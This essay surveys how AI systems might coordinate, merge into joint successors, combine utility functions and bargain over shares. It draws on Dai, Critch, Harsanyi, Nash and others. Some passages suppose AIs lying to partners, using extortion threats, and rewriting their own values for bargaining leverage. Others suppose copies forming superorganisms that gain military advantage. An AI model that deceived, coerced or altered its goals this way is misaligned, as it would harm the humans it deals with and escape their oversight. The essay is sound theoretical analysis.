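Agents that know they have the same goals can coordinate by talking, because they can believe each other's announcements, unlike the two sides in Fearon's bargaining model. Talking works less well when there is no time for it or messages don't get through. The agents also need to know that their goals match, which they may have to verify.

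Agreement on goals is also not enough when the best plan gives agents different jobs. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total payoff is highest if exactly two players cooperate. When all three share their payoffs equally, the three possible pairs of cooperators are equally good, so the players have no basis for choosing one. Copies of one program could have the same problem if they all reason identically from the same information. Giving each copy a serial number would solve it, provided they had agreed on how to use the numbers.

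#### Different information and different beliefs

Suppose two copies of the paperclip maker run a factory together. Defences would use up 20 paperclips, and an attack on the undefended factory would destroy 100. One copy has seen signs of an enemy and puts the chance of attack at 50%, so it wants to build the defences. The other hasn't seen these signs and puts the chance at 10%, so it doesn't. They have the same utility function, but each expects the other's plan to leave them with fewer paperclips.

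If the copies disagree only because they have seen different evidence, the first can share what it has seen. But if they have learned to interpret such evidence differently, they may still disagree after sharing everything. The first copy then has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it expects a false report to lead to more paperclips, which both copies want. Identical goals remove the usual reasons to lie, but an agent may still have one if it thinks its partner is mistaken.

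### Would copies of one AI coordinate cheaply?

Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI could run far larger organisations than humans can, because their values match. Large companies have many advantages, but their coordination costs grow faster than their workforce, so they eventually stop expanding. Dai attributed most of these costs to differences in values, which create agency costs and lead people to hide information that others could use against them.

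Dai gives the example of a monopolist that doesn't know how much each customer would pay. If it knew, it could charge each customer slightly less than that, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. But customers would understate what they were willing to pay, so the monopolist sets a price that some of them won't pay. Two copies with the same values could ask each other for the truth.

This would work even for AIs that have no explicit utility function, unlike a merger of utility functions. For instance, the copies could all be trying to do what one person wants. Dai concluded that a company staffed by such AIs would eliminate "almost all" of its internal coordination costs, including bad equilibria in general. The claim about bad equilibria seems too strong because, as in the stag hunt, agents with identical goals can still get stuck in one if they don't know what to expect from each other.

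The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the comments on Dai's post. Parts of an AI system may know different things and be good at different tasks, and keeping them all informed may take a lot of resources. In Shah's experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company, so even perfectly loyal workers would have the same problem.

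Dai replied that such a company could let each division run almost like a separate business. A chief executive would step in only when coordinating the divisions would help, such as by having them charge each other efficient prices. Shah pointed out that these divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose a way to tell which ones worked well. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money without benefiting the rest of the company. Shah answered that this might not help if a failing division had become the only supplier of what it made.

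Shah became more convinced that conflicting aims hurt companies significantly more than these other problems do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, mainly because of the economist Robin Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Hanson said many other factors affect coordination, but Dai couldn't find a list of them and got no answer when he asked. The remark is hard to assess without that list, although the examples above support its central claim.

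Copies might also reduce the costs that worried Shah. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines a company run by a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and later absorbs what they learned. The copies exchange their internal representations directly, so they almost never misunderstand each other. According to the essay, the company would still need feedback from the market, because the plans of a very large organisation can drift from reality. The essay gives only a 25% chance that this picture is roughly right.

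Copies may not keep the same goals, either. *AGIs as collectives*, a post about groups of AIs that work together, says that members could start out identical but have different goals, and expects any such group to need rules for sharing information. It also describes a problem with training a group on a shared reward. An AI's early attempts at a new skill may get in the others' way and lower the group's reward, so the AI learns to stop trying, even if the skill would eventually have helped everyone. How well copies of current language models coordinate is an empirical question.

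#### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010) considers a more extreme kind of loyalty in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, which discusses software that reproduces individual human brains. Because anyone with the right computers could copy these minds cheaply, Shulman expects competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, a copy that would accept deletion when it was no longer useful would be cheaper to employ than one that demanded to go on running.

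Dai thinks that copied AIs could form larger superorganisms than copied humans. A company that chose the best human mind for each job would end up with minds that had different values. If it copied only one person to keep the values the same, it would have to use that person for jobs that others could do better. Copies of an AI could probably specialise and still share the same values.

Members of a superorganism may coordinate better with each other and still fight outsiders. Shulman argues that a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could quickly gain a large economic and military lead, so others might drop their own restrictions to keep up. He adds that a society dominated by superorganisms could be much more willing to risk massive casualties. A government may avoid a war because its soldiers don't want to die, but it would lose that reason if its soldiers were copies that cared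 only about the group.

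## What would a merged utility function look like?

Before two AIs can build a joint successor, they have to specify what it should maximise. Dai first proposed a weighted average of their utility functions. If the AIs have the same beliefs, there is a strong mathematical argument for something close to this. If they disagree about facts, the same argument leads to a successor that gradually favours whichever AI made the better predictions.

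### Why a weighted sum?

A *policy* is a plan for what the successor will do in every situation. Each policy gives each AI some expected utility, so it corresponds to a point on a graph with one AI's expected utility on each axis. The successor could also toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies. The resulting point would lie on the straight line between the two policies' points. This makes the set of achievable points *convex*, meaning it has no dents.

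Through any point on the Pareto frontier of a convex set, you can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of the line is a rate of exchange between the two utilities, which fixes the weights. No other achievable point has a higher weighted sum at those weights. *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay about this result, applies it to a person with several conflicting values. If the person's choices don't maximise any weighted sum of those values, some other policy would serve at least one value better and none of them worse.

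In the paperclip and thumbtack example, each unit of matter can be made into either two of the object it suits or one of the other. Suppose the successor maximises *w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × thumbtacks.

| Weight on paperclips (*w*) | What the successor makes |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 150 thumbtacks |
| Exactly 1/3 | Anything on the frontier between 150 thumbtacks and 100 of each |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 100 of each |
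| Exactly 2/3 | Anything on the frontier between 100 of each and 150 paperclips |
| Above 2/3 | 150 paperclips |

The deal that gave 110 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks is on the frontier, but no weight makes the successor prefer it to every other option. At a weight of exactly 2/3, the successor would be indifferent between that deal and making only paperclips.

These jumps occur because each AI values every extra object as much as the last. If each extra object mattered less than the last, the frontier would curve, and each pair of weights would select a single point on it. For instance, suppose all the matter is alike and each AI's utility is the logarithm of the amount used for its product. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then divide the matter 60-40. This is perhaps the simplest way to interpret the 60-40 mix in Alexander's essay.

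### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums from a different direction in 1955, by asking how a group's preferences relate to those of its members. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof and suggests uses that range from a family's decisions to those of alien species with common projects. The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it rests on three assumptions:

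- Every member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard definition of rational choice under uncertainty.
- The group's own preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

An agent that satisfies four axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, although its program needn't contain one. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it ranks a lottery between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the one in the middle. The last axiom, *independence*, requires that mixing the same alternative into both options in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% brings the same thing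 in both cases.

Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. Otherwise, some shift in probability between outcomes would change the group's expected utility without changing any member's. Every member would be indifferent to the shift but the group would not, which contradicts the third assumption.

That assumption still allows negative weights, since a group that wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would be indifferent between two options whenever all its members were. A slightly stronger assumption, that the group likes X at least as much as Y whenever every member does, rules out negative weights.

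The most controversial requirement is that the group itself satisfy the axioms. The argument with the ruler avoids this by assuming only that the successor can randomise and that the AIs won't settle for a policy if another would be better for both.

Neither argument determines how large the weights should be, and the weights have no meaning until the AIs choose units for their utility functions. Multiplying an AI's utility function by a positive number doesn't change its choices. Suppose the thumbtack maker counts boxes of ten thumbtacks instead of single thumbtacks. It wants the same things as before, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the successor now makes only paperclips, because two thumbtacks count for 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and one paperclip counts for 0.6. Rescaling both functions to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best would remove this ambiguity, but the AIs would have to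 agree on which outcomes to include. Rescaling also wouldn't settle how to negotiate the weights.

### Compromises that need a coin toss

Dai's first counterexample shows how badly a fixed sum can fail. Two AIs each need at least 60% of the universe, one for paperclips and the other for staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

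Suppose a successor that pursued only paperclips would reach 60% with probability 0.90, one that pursued only staples would do so with probability 0.88, and a war would give each AI a probability of 0.30. At equal weights, the successor pursues only paperclips. The staple maker's probability would then be zero, compared with 0.30 in a war, so it refuses to merge. If the weight on staples rises above about 0.506, the successor pursues only staples, and the paperclip maker refuses instead.

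If the successor tossed a coin to choose its goal, the two AIs' chances would be 45% and 44%, well above the 30% they expect from war. But an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, because a gamble's value lies between the values of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory.

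Vladimir Slepnev proposed that the AIs could reach the whole frontier without building such an AI by putting the randomness into the construction process instead of the successor's preferences. Where the frontier has a corner or a curve, they can give the successor a weighted sum of their utility functions. Where it is flat, many policies have the same weighted sum, so the construction process randomly selects one of several utility functions to install. In the staple example, it installs "maximise paperclips" or "maximise staples" with equal probability. Either way, the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

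The same method can deliver the deal of 110 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks on average. The construction process gives the successor equal weights with probability 0.8, so that it makes 100 of each, and otherwise builds it to make only paperclips.

Slepnev also allowed tie-breaking rules, such as "maximise U + V, and among equally good options choose the one with the highest U". These can select the end of a flat stretch. A tie-break is unnecessary if the stretch ends in a sharp corner, because slightly different weights would also select that corner. It helps where the stretch bends smoothly into a curve, because no weights select only the point where the bend begins.

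Both AIs have to hand over their resources before the draw. Otherwise the loser can withdraw and fight, like the paperclip maker that lost the lottery for the universe.

Flat frontiers may also be less common than these examples suggest, because uncertainty about the resources each product needs can make a fixed sum attractive. Suppose all the matter in a universe could make 110 of whichever product needs less matter or 100 of the other, and each product is equally likely to be the one that needs less. If the AIs split the matter equally, each expects 52.5 of its own product. If a successor with equal weights makes only the product that needs less matter, each AI expects 55. They don't need a coin toss, because the uncertainty already randomizes the outcome. But one AI will get nothing, and it would want to leave the merger as soon as it learned which product needed less matter.

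### When the AIs disagree about facts

In Dai's second counterexample, unlike the cases so far, the AIs disagree about the probabilities of some outcomes. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different *priors* (the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence).

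If they stay separate, each AI tries its own guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they instead merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, and each original gave the other's guess almost no chance, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of about 45%. Trying either one is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged AI leaves the safe alone. Both originals can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

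Talking might not be enough to bring the AIs to agreement. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch discussed a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that agents with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once their beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch thinks that neither condition comes close to holding among people, who have different genes and cultures and often discover that they were using words differently. AIs with different designs and training might not start from the same prior either.

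#### Critch's rule

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a joint machine must do if neither party is to miss a gain that would cost the other nothing. The machine makes a series of observations and acts after each one. Both parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

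*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first party's original weight, P₁ is the probability this party assigned in advance to everything the machine has since observed (given the machine's actions), and E₁ is the party's expected utility, calculated from its own beliefs. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second party. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, rather than averaging the two parties' beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted the evidence.

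Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and 10% sure that it will see a green one, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot gives their utilities fixed, equal weights, it always cuts the cake in half, because that gives an average utility of 20, while giving one person the whole cake gives an average of 15. But Alice and Bob would both rather bet on the color, with Alice getting the whole cake if it looks red and Bob getting it if it looks green, because each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

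Under Critch's rule, the robot carries out this bet. If it sees red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The weights started out equal, so after rescaling to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so Alice gets it all. Critch proves that every robot with fixed weights is worse than this one for at least one of the two people, by that person's own estimate.

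The proof uses an imaginary machine that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In each world, a different party is right about the facts, and the machine should serve that party's utility. The original weights are the machine's initial probabilities for the two worlds. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two parties exactly when it is optimal for this machine, for some choice of weights. As the machine makes observations, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the weights shift with them. Critch treats the link between being right about the facts and having the right values as a convenient fiction, not a discovery about ethics.

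If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Dai's two AIs could also merge under this rule. Suppose each AI's dollar pays to try its own guess at the safe's combination, and only the AI whose guess works gets the contents. The successor values each guess using the beliefs of the AI that made it, so it tries both. If one guess opens the safe, the AI that made it gains weight in every later decision.

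#### How quickly the weights shift

Even a small difference in beliefs can eventually leave one party with almost no influence. Suppose the successor watches for an event that happens 60% of the time. One AI predicted 60% and the other 50%, and they started with equal weights. If the event occurs in 60 of the first 100 observations, the better forecaster's weight is then about 7.5 times the other's, and after 500 observations in the same proportion it is more than 20,000 times the other's.

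The event needn't matter to either party. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the successor to someone holding the stakes in a bet on the year Michael Jackson was born. The year affects nothing either bettor plans to do, but it determines who gets the money. In a merger, the stakes are control over the successor's future decisions.

Desai, Critch and Russell showed the shift in a small experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a simulated agent on a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other party wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that it had a 20% chance of slipping on each move. When moves did always succeed, the agent initially headed for the second goal, then turned towards the first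 after eight moves. By then, the second party's weight relative to the first party's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value.

When the same policy ran in the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so that party immediately lost all its weight. An AI that assigns zero probability to an event before a merger can lose its whole share if that event happens.

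Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would see its prospects during each run. The party that expected slips stayed optimistic until the agent changed direction, when its expected reward dropped sharply. At that point, it might want to end the arrangement. The experiment is far too simple to show what real parties would do, but it illustrates why Critch's rule needs a strong commitment, which a completed merger could provide.

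#### Better information and honest reporting

The rule also assumes that each party has already learned what it can from the other's beliefs. If Bob has made observations that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence before she bets against it. Critch suggests she might give up some weight in exchange for his information, but leaves the terms for future work. Either party might also misreport its beliefs or exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect it.

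Critch does not recommend the rule as a fair way to share control. In the interview with Filan, he called it partly a negative result, because people could sign up to an arrangement that looks excellent to all of them and then lose their influence if some of their beliefs turn out to be wrong. He saw a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. Letting people bet on their beliefs makes them more willing to share a machine, which could help prevent a conflict over it, but it rewards whoever was better informed at the start. He hoped the parties would share information first, and said that little follow-up work had appeared.

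### Is a bet a good reason to agree?

Some economists argue that the rest of society should give no weight to an agreement of this kind. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying, so he will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Both men are that sure, so both prefer the duel, but at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances.

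The usual Pareto condition requires society to prefer whatever all its members prefer, so society would have to favour the duel. Gilboa and colleagues call such agreement *spurious unanimity*, since the men want opposite outcomes and both favour the duel only because they disagree about who will win. They argue that this agreement gives society no reason to support the duel, but they don't claim that society should forbid it.

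They propose to apply the condition only to options where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its beliefs are a weighted sum of its members' beliefs. Economists had already shown that the unrestricted condition generally rules out any such combination unless one member dictates the result.

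This brings back the averaged beliefs that caused the problem in the safe example. A successor that starts from averaged beliefs will give more weight to the better forecaster's beliefs as evidence supports them, but it won't give more weight to that forecaster's values.

The safe example illustrates Gilboa and colleagues' concern. If only the AI with the right combination gets the contents, at most one of the two guesses can pay off. Together, the AIs would get at most 3 from trying both, compared with 4 from spending their dollars elsewhere. An outsider can see this without knowing the combination, and so can both AIs, but each expects the other to lose.

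That doesn't make the AIs any more willing to accept averaged beliefs. Each expects 2.7 if it stays separate and only 2 from a successor that leaves the safe alone, so the merger would have to offer each of them more than 0.7 in other benefits. Gilboa and colleagues ask what society should endorse, whereas Dai and Critch ask what two parties would agree to. Critch's rule is therefore the better guide to which mergers AIs would accept, but their agreement to a merger may be very weak evidence that it is good for them.

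Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, later proposed a test for telling the two kinds of agreement apart. An agreement counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and some single set of beliefs could justify it for all of them. The duel fails because the two men can't both have more than a five-sixths chance of winning. The cake bet also fails, since Alice should prefer it to half the cake only if red has a probability above two-thirds, and Bob only if green does. A merger that avoids a destructive war would pass, because both AIs could prefer it even if they agreed on the odds.

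Averaging beliefs can go wrong when agents hold private information. Suppose a safe has three possible combinations. One AI has evidence that rules out the first, another has evidence that rules out the third, and each thinks the remaining two are equally likely. Pooling their evidence would leave only the second combination, but averaging their beliefs would give it a probability of only 50%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this kind of objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can require society to go against what everyone would prefer after sharing what they know. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool their information.

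### Which beliefs should the AIs use?

Alice likes the cake bet before the robot sees the cake, but if the cake turns out to be green, she would rather have half. Critch's rule holds her to her earlier judgement. The rule is *updateless* because it chooses the whole policy using the parties' initial beliefs and doesn't reopen the bargain when they learn more.

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Dai asked which beliefs to use when judging whether a policy is Pareto optimal. A policy that looks Pareto optimal by today's beliefs may not have looked so by yesterday's, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. Dai also argued that an agent can always reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without maximising any one weighted sum, because it may need different weights for different sets of options.

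For example, suppose the successor follows the rule "make as many as possible, in equal numbers". In the universe described earlier, it makes 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, which fits any weight on paperclips between 1/3 and 2/3. In another universe, each of the 100 units of matter can become three paperclips or one thumbtack, so the successor makes 75 of each. This is also on the frontier, but it fits only a weight of 1/4, so no single weight fits both choices.

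There is a good reply if the AIs can plan ahead. If they consider the two universes equally likely, the equal-numbers rule gives each of them 87.5 objects on average. They could instead tell the successor to make 150 thumbtacks in the first universe, and 210 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks in the second. This plan averages 105 paperclips and 90 thumbtacks, which is better for both AIs. A weight of 1/4 is consistent with both parts of the plan. Once the AIs have probabilities for the situations they might face, the argument for fixed weights applies to the whole plan.

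Dai accepted that this works for any given prior, but pointed out that a different prior would lead to different weights. So no single utility function reproduces the decision procedure in general, and Pareto optimality alone doesn't show that an agent should become an expected-utility maximiser rather than run some other algorithm. If the AIs have to solve a bargaining problem to find the weights, they could also program the successor to carry out the solution directly. They may gain nothing by converting it into weights from which the successor would work out the same answer again.

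The better plan also requires trust. In the first universe, the paperclip maker gets nothing and has to accept this because of what it would have received in a universe that turned out not to exist.

### Must the successor maximise expected utility?

Some researchers think merging AIs should aim for *coalitional agency* instead of a single utility function. In coalitional agency, the combined agent consists of smaller agents that continue to cooperate and compete under agreed rules.

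One of their reasons is that a weighted sum is rigid. If Alice and Bob each value every slice of cake equally, a successor that maximizes the sum will give everything to Alice, give everything to Bob, or not care who gets what. In the last case, a tiny incentive could determine who gets the whole cake. Alice and Bob may want the successor to care about treating them fairly, but a weighted sum of their utilities does not include fairness as a separate value.

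The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom for a similar reason. He argues that a rational agent should be able to lock in a value such as fairness because of an earlier agreement, or even one it would have made. In the staple example, a successor committed to fairness could prefer a coin toss to either certain outcome. The axiom forbids this because it doesn't allow a mixture to be better than every outcome in it. Without independence for the group, Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies.

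Slepnev objected that the case for a utility maximiser doesn't depend on Harsanyi's assumption about the group. If the AIs' expected utilities from a merger are below the Pareto frontier, they could agree on another merger that is better for both. They may argue over which point on the frontier to choose, but neither has a reason to stay below it. Every point on the frontier corresponds to a weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss at the start if the frontier is flat there. Slepnev expected realistic agents to have more complicated preferences than a love of cake, so the frontier would usually curve and they wouldn't need the coin toss.

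Defenders of coalitional agency reply that the merger that is best in theory may be unsafe for anyone to enter. Spouses who decide separately will sometimes work against each other. They could avoid this by making one of them a dictator who gives proper weight to the other's wishes. But the other would have to trust the dictator to keep doing so, and most people would rather accept some inefficiency and keep some power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason.

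Two AIs may have no way to learn each other's utility functions except by asking, which gives both a reason to lie. An *incentive-compatible* procedure would address this, because each agent does best by following its rules honestly. A familiar procedure that doesn't require either agent to declare its utilities is for one to cut the cake and the other to choose a piece.

Suppose the paperclip maker divides the 100 units of matter into two piles and the thumbtack maker picks one. If the paperclip maker knows what the other wants, it can put 37.5 units of thumbtack-suited matter in one pile and everything else in the other. Either pile would give the thumbtack maker 75 thumbtacks, so a tiny addition to the first would make it choose that one. The paperclip maker keeps the rest and makes 112.5 paperclips. This outcome is on the frontier, and neither side had to declare its utility function.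 But if the paperclip maker knew nothing about the other's preferences and put half of each kind of matter in each pile, they would get only 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks, when they could have had 100 of each.

A coalition that has to make many kinds of decisions would need more elaborate rules. One proposal would combine the members' predictions through a betting market, let them bid for the right to carry out plans, and settle differences over values by voting. Such rules might also work better in situations nobody foresaw, since each member would keep some control over later decisions. The proposal is still a sketch, and nobody has shown that such a coalition would hold together or come close to the frontier.

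The two sides disagree mainly about which mergers are possible. If the AIs can verify each other's goals and watch the successor being built, Slepnev's argument is convincing, because keeping separate centres of power would forgo gains that both could have had. If they can't, they can achieve only arrangements that each AI can trust, and the best of these may not be a single agent with a single utility function. AIs whose goals can't be read from their programs are more likely to be in the second position.

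## How would agents agree on each one's share?

A completed merger would bind two AIs to their compromise, but it wouldn't determine which compromise they choose. In the war example, where the prize is 100, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. A joint successor could deliver 51-49 or 69-31 equally well. But whatever A gains from a different split, B loses, so they have to agree on one before they can build the successor.

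### Is bargaining or enforcement the harder problem?

Slepnev, who proposed randomising over weights, divides any conflict into bargaining, which is choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, and enforcement, which is getting there without cheating. He expects AIs to find enforcement fairly easy, since they could inspect each other's code or build a successor together. He thinks bargaining is hard, because people have often tried and failed to find a fair way to choose among efficient outcomes. When Dai argued in 2019 that AIs would coordinate easily, Slepnev replied that bargaining is a big obstacle to human cooperation and asked what would make it easier for AIs.

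Dai answered that enforcing deals usually seems to be the bigger problem. Employees of large companies shirk, build empires and fight each other for influence, and nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics chase publications partly because a university can easily enforce a promise to reward papers, but not a promise to reward work on the most important problems. Slepnev's counterexamples were two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. On war, Dai replied that the ten-sided die fails because the loser can still attack. Dai added that AIs with access to their own utility functions might use formal bargaining rules, but that better enforcement alone would probably make coordination much easier.

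Dai's examples are good evidence that humans lack enforcement, but weaker evidence that AIs would find bargaining easy, because the employees and academics in them have mostly agreed on who gets what and are failing to keep to the agreement. Two AIs that can merge have already solved enforcement, so the main thing left to dispute is each one's share. They may even bargain harder over a merger than over a trade agreement, because a merger fixes each side's share of everything the successor will ever control, while a trade agreement covers a few goods for a few years.

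Greater intelligence might not help agents agree on their shares. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that there may be no single rational way to act when several agents interact. Even extremely capable agents might make incompatible demands because they start from different priors or take different shortcuts when they can't compute everything.

### Three rules for dividing the gains

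Economists have proposed several formal rules. One, the *Nash bargaining solution*, selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. In the war example, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A gets *x*, the product is (*x* − 50) × (70 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 60. Each side then gains 10 compared with war. Splitting by each side's chance of victory also gives A 60, because A would win 60% of the time.

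The two rules give the same split here only because war costs both sides the same. If war cost B 30 instead of 10, fighting would be worth only 10 to B. The Nash solution would then give A 70 and B 30, while dividing by chance of victory would still give them 60 and 40.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the most it could get from a deal the other would still accept. When both agents value what they are dividing in proportion to its amount, as in the war example, this produces the same split as the Nash solution. In the example of the universe of paperclips and thumbtacks, however, the three rules give different results.

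| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected result) | 72 | 48 |
| Nash solution | 100 | 100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 105.5 | 89 |
| Objects in a 60-40 ratio, matching the odds of victory | 112.5 | 75 |

An acceptable deal can produce at most 126 paperclips, which would leave the thumbtack maker with the 48 thumbtacks it expects from war. The most thumbtacks a deal can produce is 114. The largest possible gains over war are therefore 54 paperclips and 66 thumbtacks, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI about 62% of its largest possible gain.

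All three rules lead to points on the Pareto frontier, and both AIs prefer all three to war. But the paperclip maker does best under the 60-40 ratio and worst under the Nash solution, and the thumbtack maker has the opposite ranking. If each AI argues for the rule that favours it, they are bargaining again, this time over which rule to use.

The Nash solution is arguably the natural choice, because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the outcome is efficient; agents in identical positions get the same; the units in which an agent measures its utility make no difference; and removing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. Because of the third condition, counting thumbtacks by the box wouldn't change the outcome, whereas it can with a weighted sum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the fourth condition and instead requires that an agent never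 lose when its own prospects improve.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could act as a focal point even for agents that can't communicate. An alternative is to rescale all the agents' utility functions to a common range and add them up, but this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. A bargaining solution avoids this by starting from the disagreement point.

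With more than two agents, the Nash solution may be unstable because some agents could gain by leaving to form a smaller group. Suppose three AIs can produce 100 by merging, any two can secure 80 without the third, and one alone gets nothing. The Nash solution gives each about 33, but two of them could leave and take 40 each. No other division would prevent this, because each pair would need at least 80 to stay, which requires a total of 120. Treutlein finds that in some cases no stable agreement improves on what agents would get without cooperating, because when two of them cooperate they harm a third.

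### What the rules reward

In the war example, A's share under the Nash solution works out as

100 × (A's chance of winning) + (B's cost of war − A's cost of war) / 2.

A can therefore gain by seeming strong. If it persuades B that A's chance of winning is 70% instead of 60%, A gets 70 instead of 60. A can also gain by seeming not to mind losses. If B believes that A doesn't mind them at all, A gets 65.

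A can also raise its share by making war worse for B. Suppose A can spend 5 on a weapon that would make B lose an extra 20 in a war without changing either side's chance of winning. A's share rises from 60 to 70, so it gains more than it spent. B has the same incentive. If both build one, the split returns to 60-40, each has wasted 5, and each would now lose 30 in a war instead of 10. Splitting by chance of victory doesn't reward such weapons, although it still rewards military strength. But if only A has the weapon, A may reject a rule that ignores it.

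An agent that is easily satisfied also gets a smaller share. Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If both value every dollar equally, the Nash solution gives them $50 each. If B's utility is instead the square root of its money, so that the first few dollars matter most, B gets about $33 under the Nash solution and $38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. B gets less because it is more averse to ending up with little. By contrast, an agent that cares only about whether it gets at least $80 gets exactly $80 under the Nash solution.

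#### Fair bargaining and extortion

Suppose two AIs hold 50 units each and have nothing to gain from trade. A can destroy 40 of B's units by giving up 1 of its own, and credibly commits to do so unless B hands over some units. If the resulting 49 for A and 10 for B count as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives A 69.5 and B 30.5, so B would have been better off not negotiating. Nash analysed bargaining in which each side chooses its threat in advance, and Treutlein shows that the result can be worse for an agent than the outcome without any cooperation. Agents could ignore threats when working out the disagreement point, but it is hard to say what counts as a threat.

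We would naturally call A an extortionist in that example because B had 50 before A made its threat. This test is less useful when the AIs are dividing something that neither yet holds. The paperclip maker would get the whole universe if the thumbtack maker didn't exist, and vice versa, so each could describe the other's claim to any share as extortion.

Miller and colleagues raise the same difficulty for an AI that tries to make itself immune to blackmail. An opponent that won't accept less than $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer. But it is hard to say how that opponent differs from one that reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 latte without payment, because all three refuse to deal unless they get their price. An AI that refused every such demand would never buy anything, and it couldn't bribe some enemies to become allies. Slepnev considers the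 line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem.

### Refusing to take less than $80

Miller and colleagues use the $100 game to show why an AI might rewrite its own values. An AI that visibly gives itself an enormous penalty for getting less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. The AI gains from this change even by its old utility function, which depended only on money. But if both agents make the change, they get nothing.

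If two flexible agents would split the money equally, the payoffs in dollars are as follows, with A's listed first.

| | B is flexible | B refuses less than $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A refuses less than $80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is another version of Chicken. If the agents choose at the same time and nothing settles who gives way, there is an equilibrium in which each refuses to give way 60% of the time, so both refuse and get nothing in 36% of cases. Each gets $32 on average, less than the $50 each would get if both were flexible. If the agents could commit to $60 instead of $80, each would do so only 20% of the time, and they would end up with nothing in 4% of cases.

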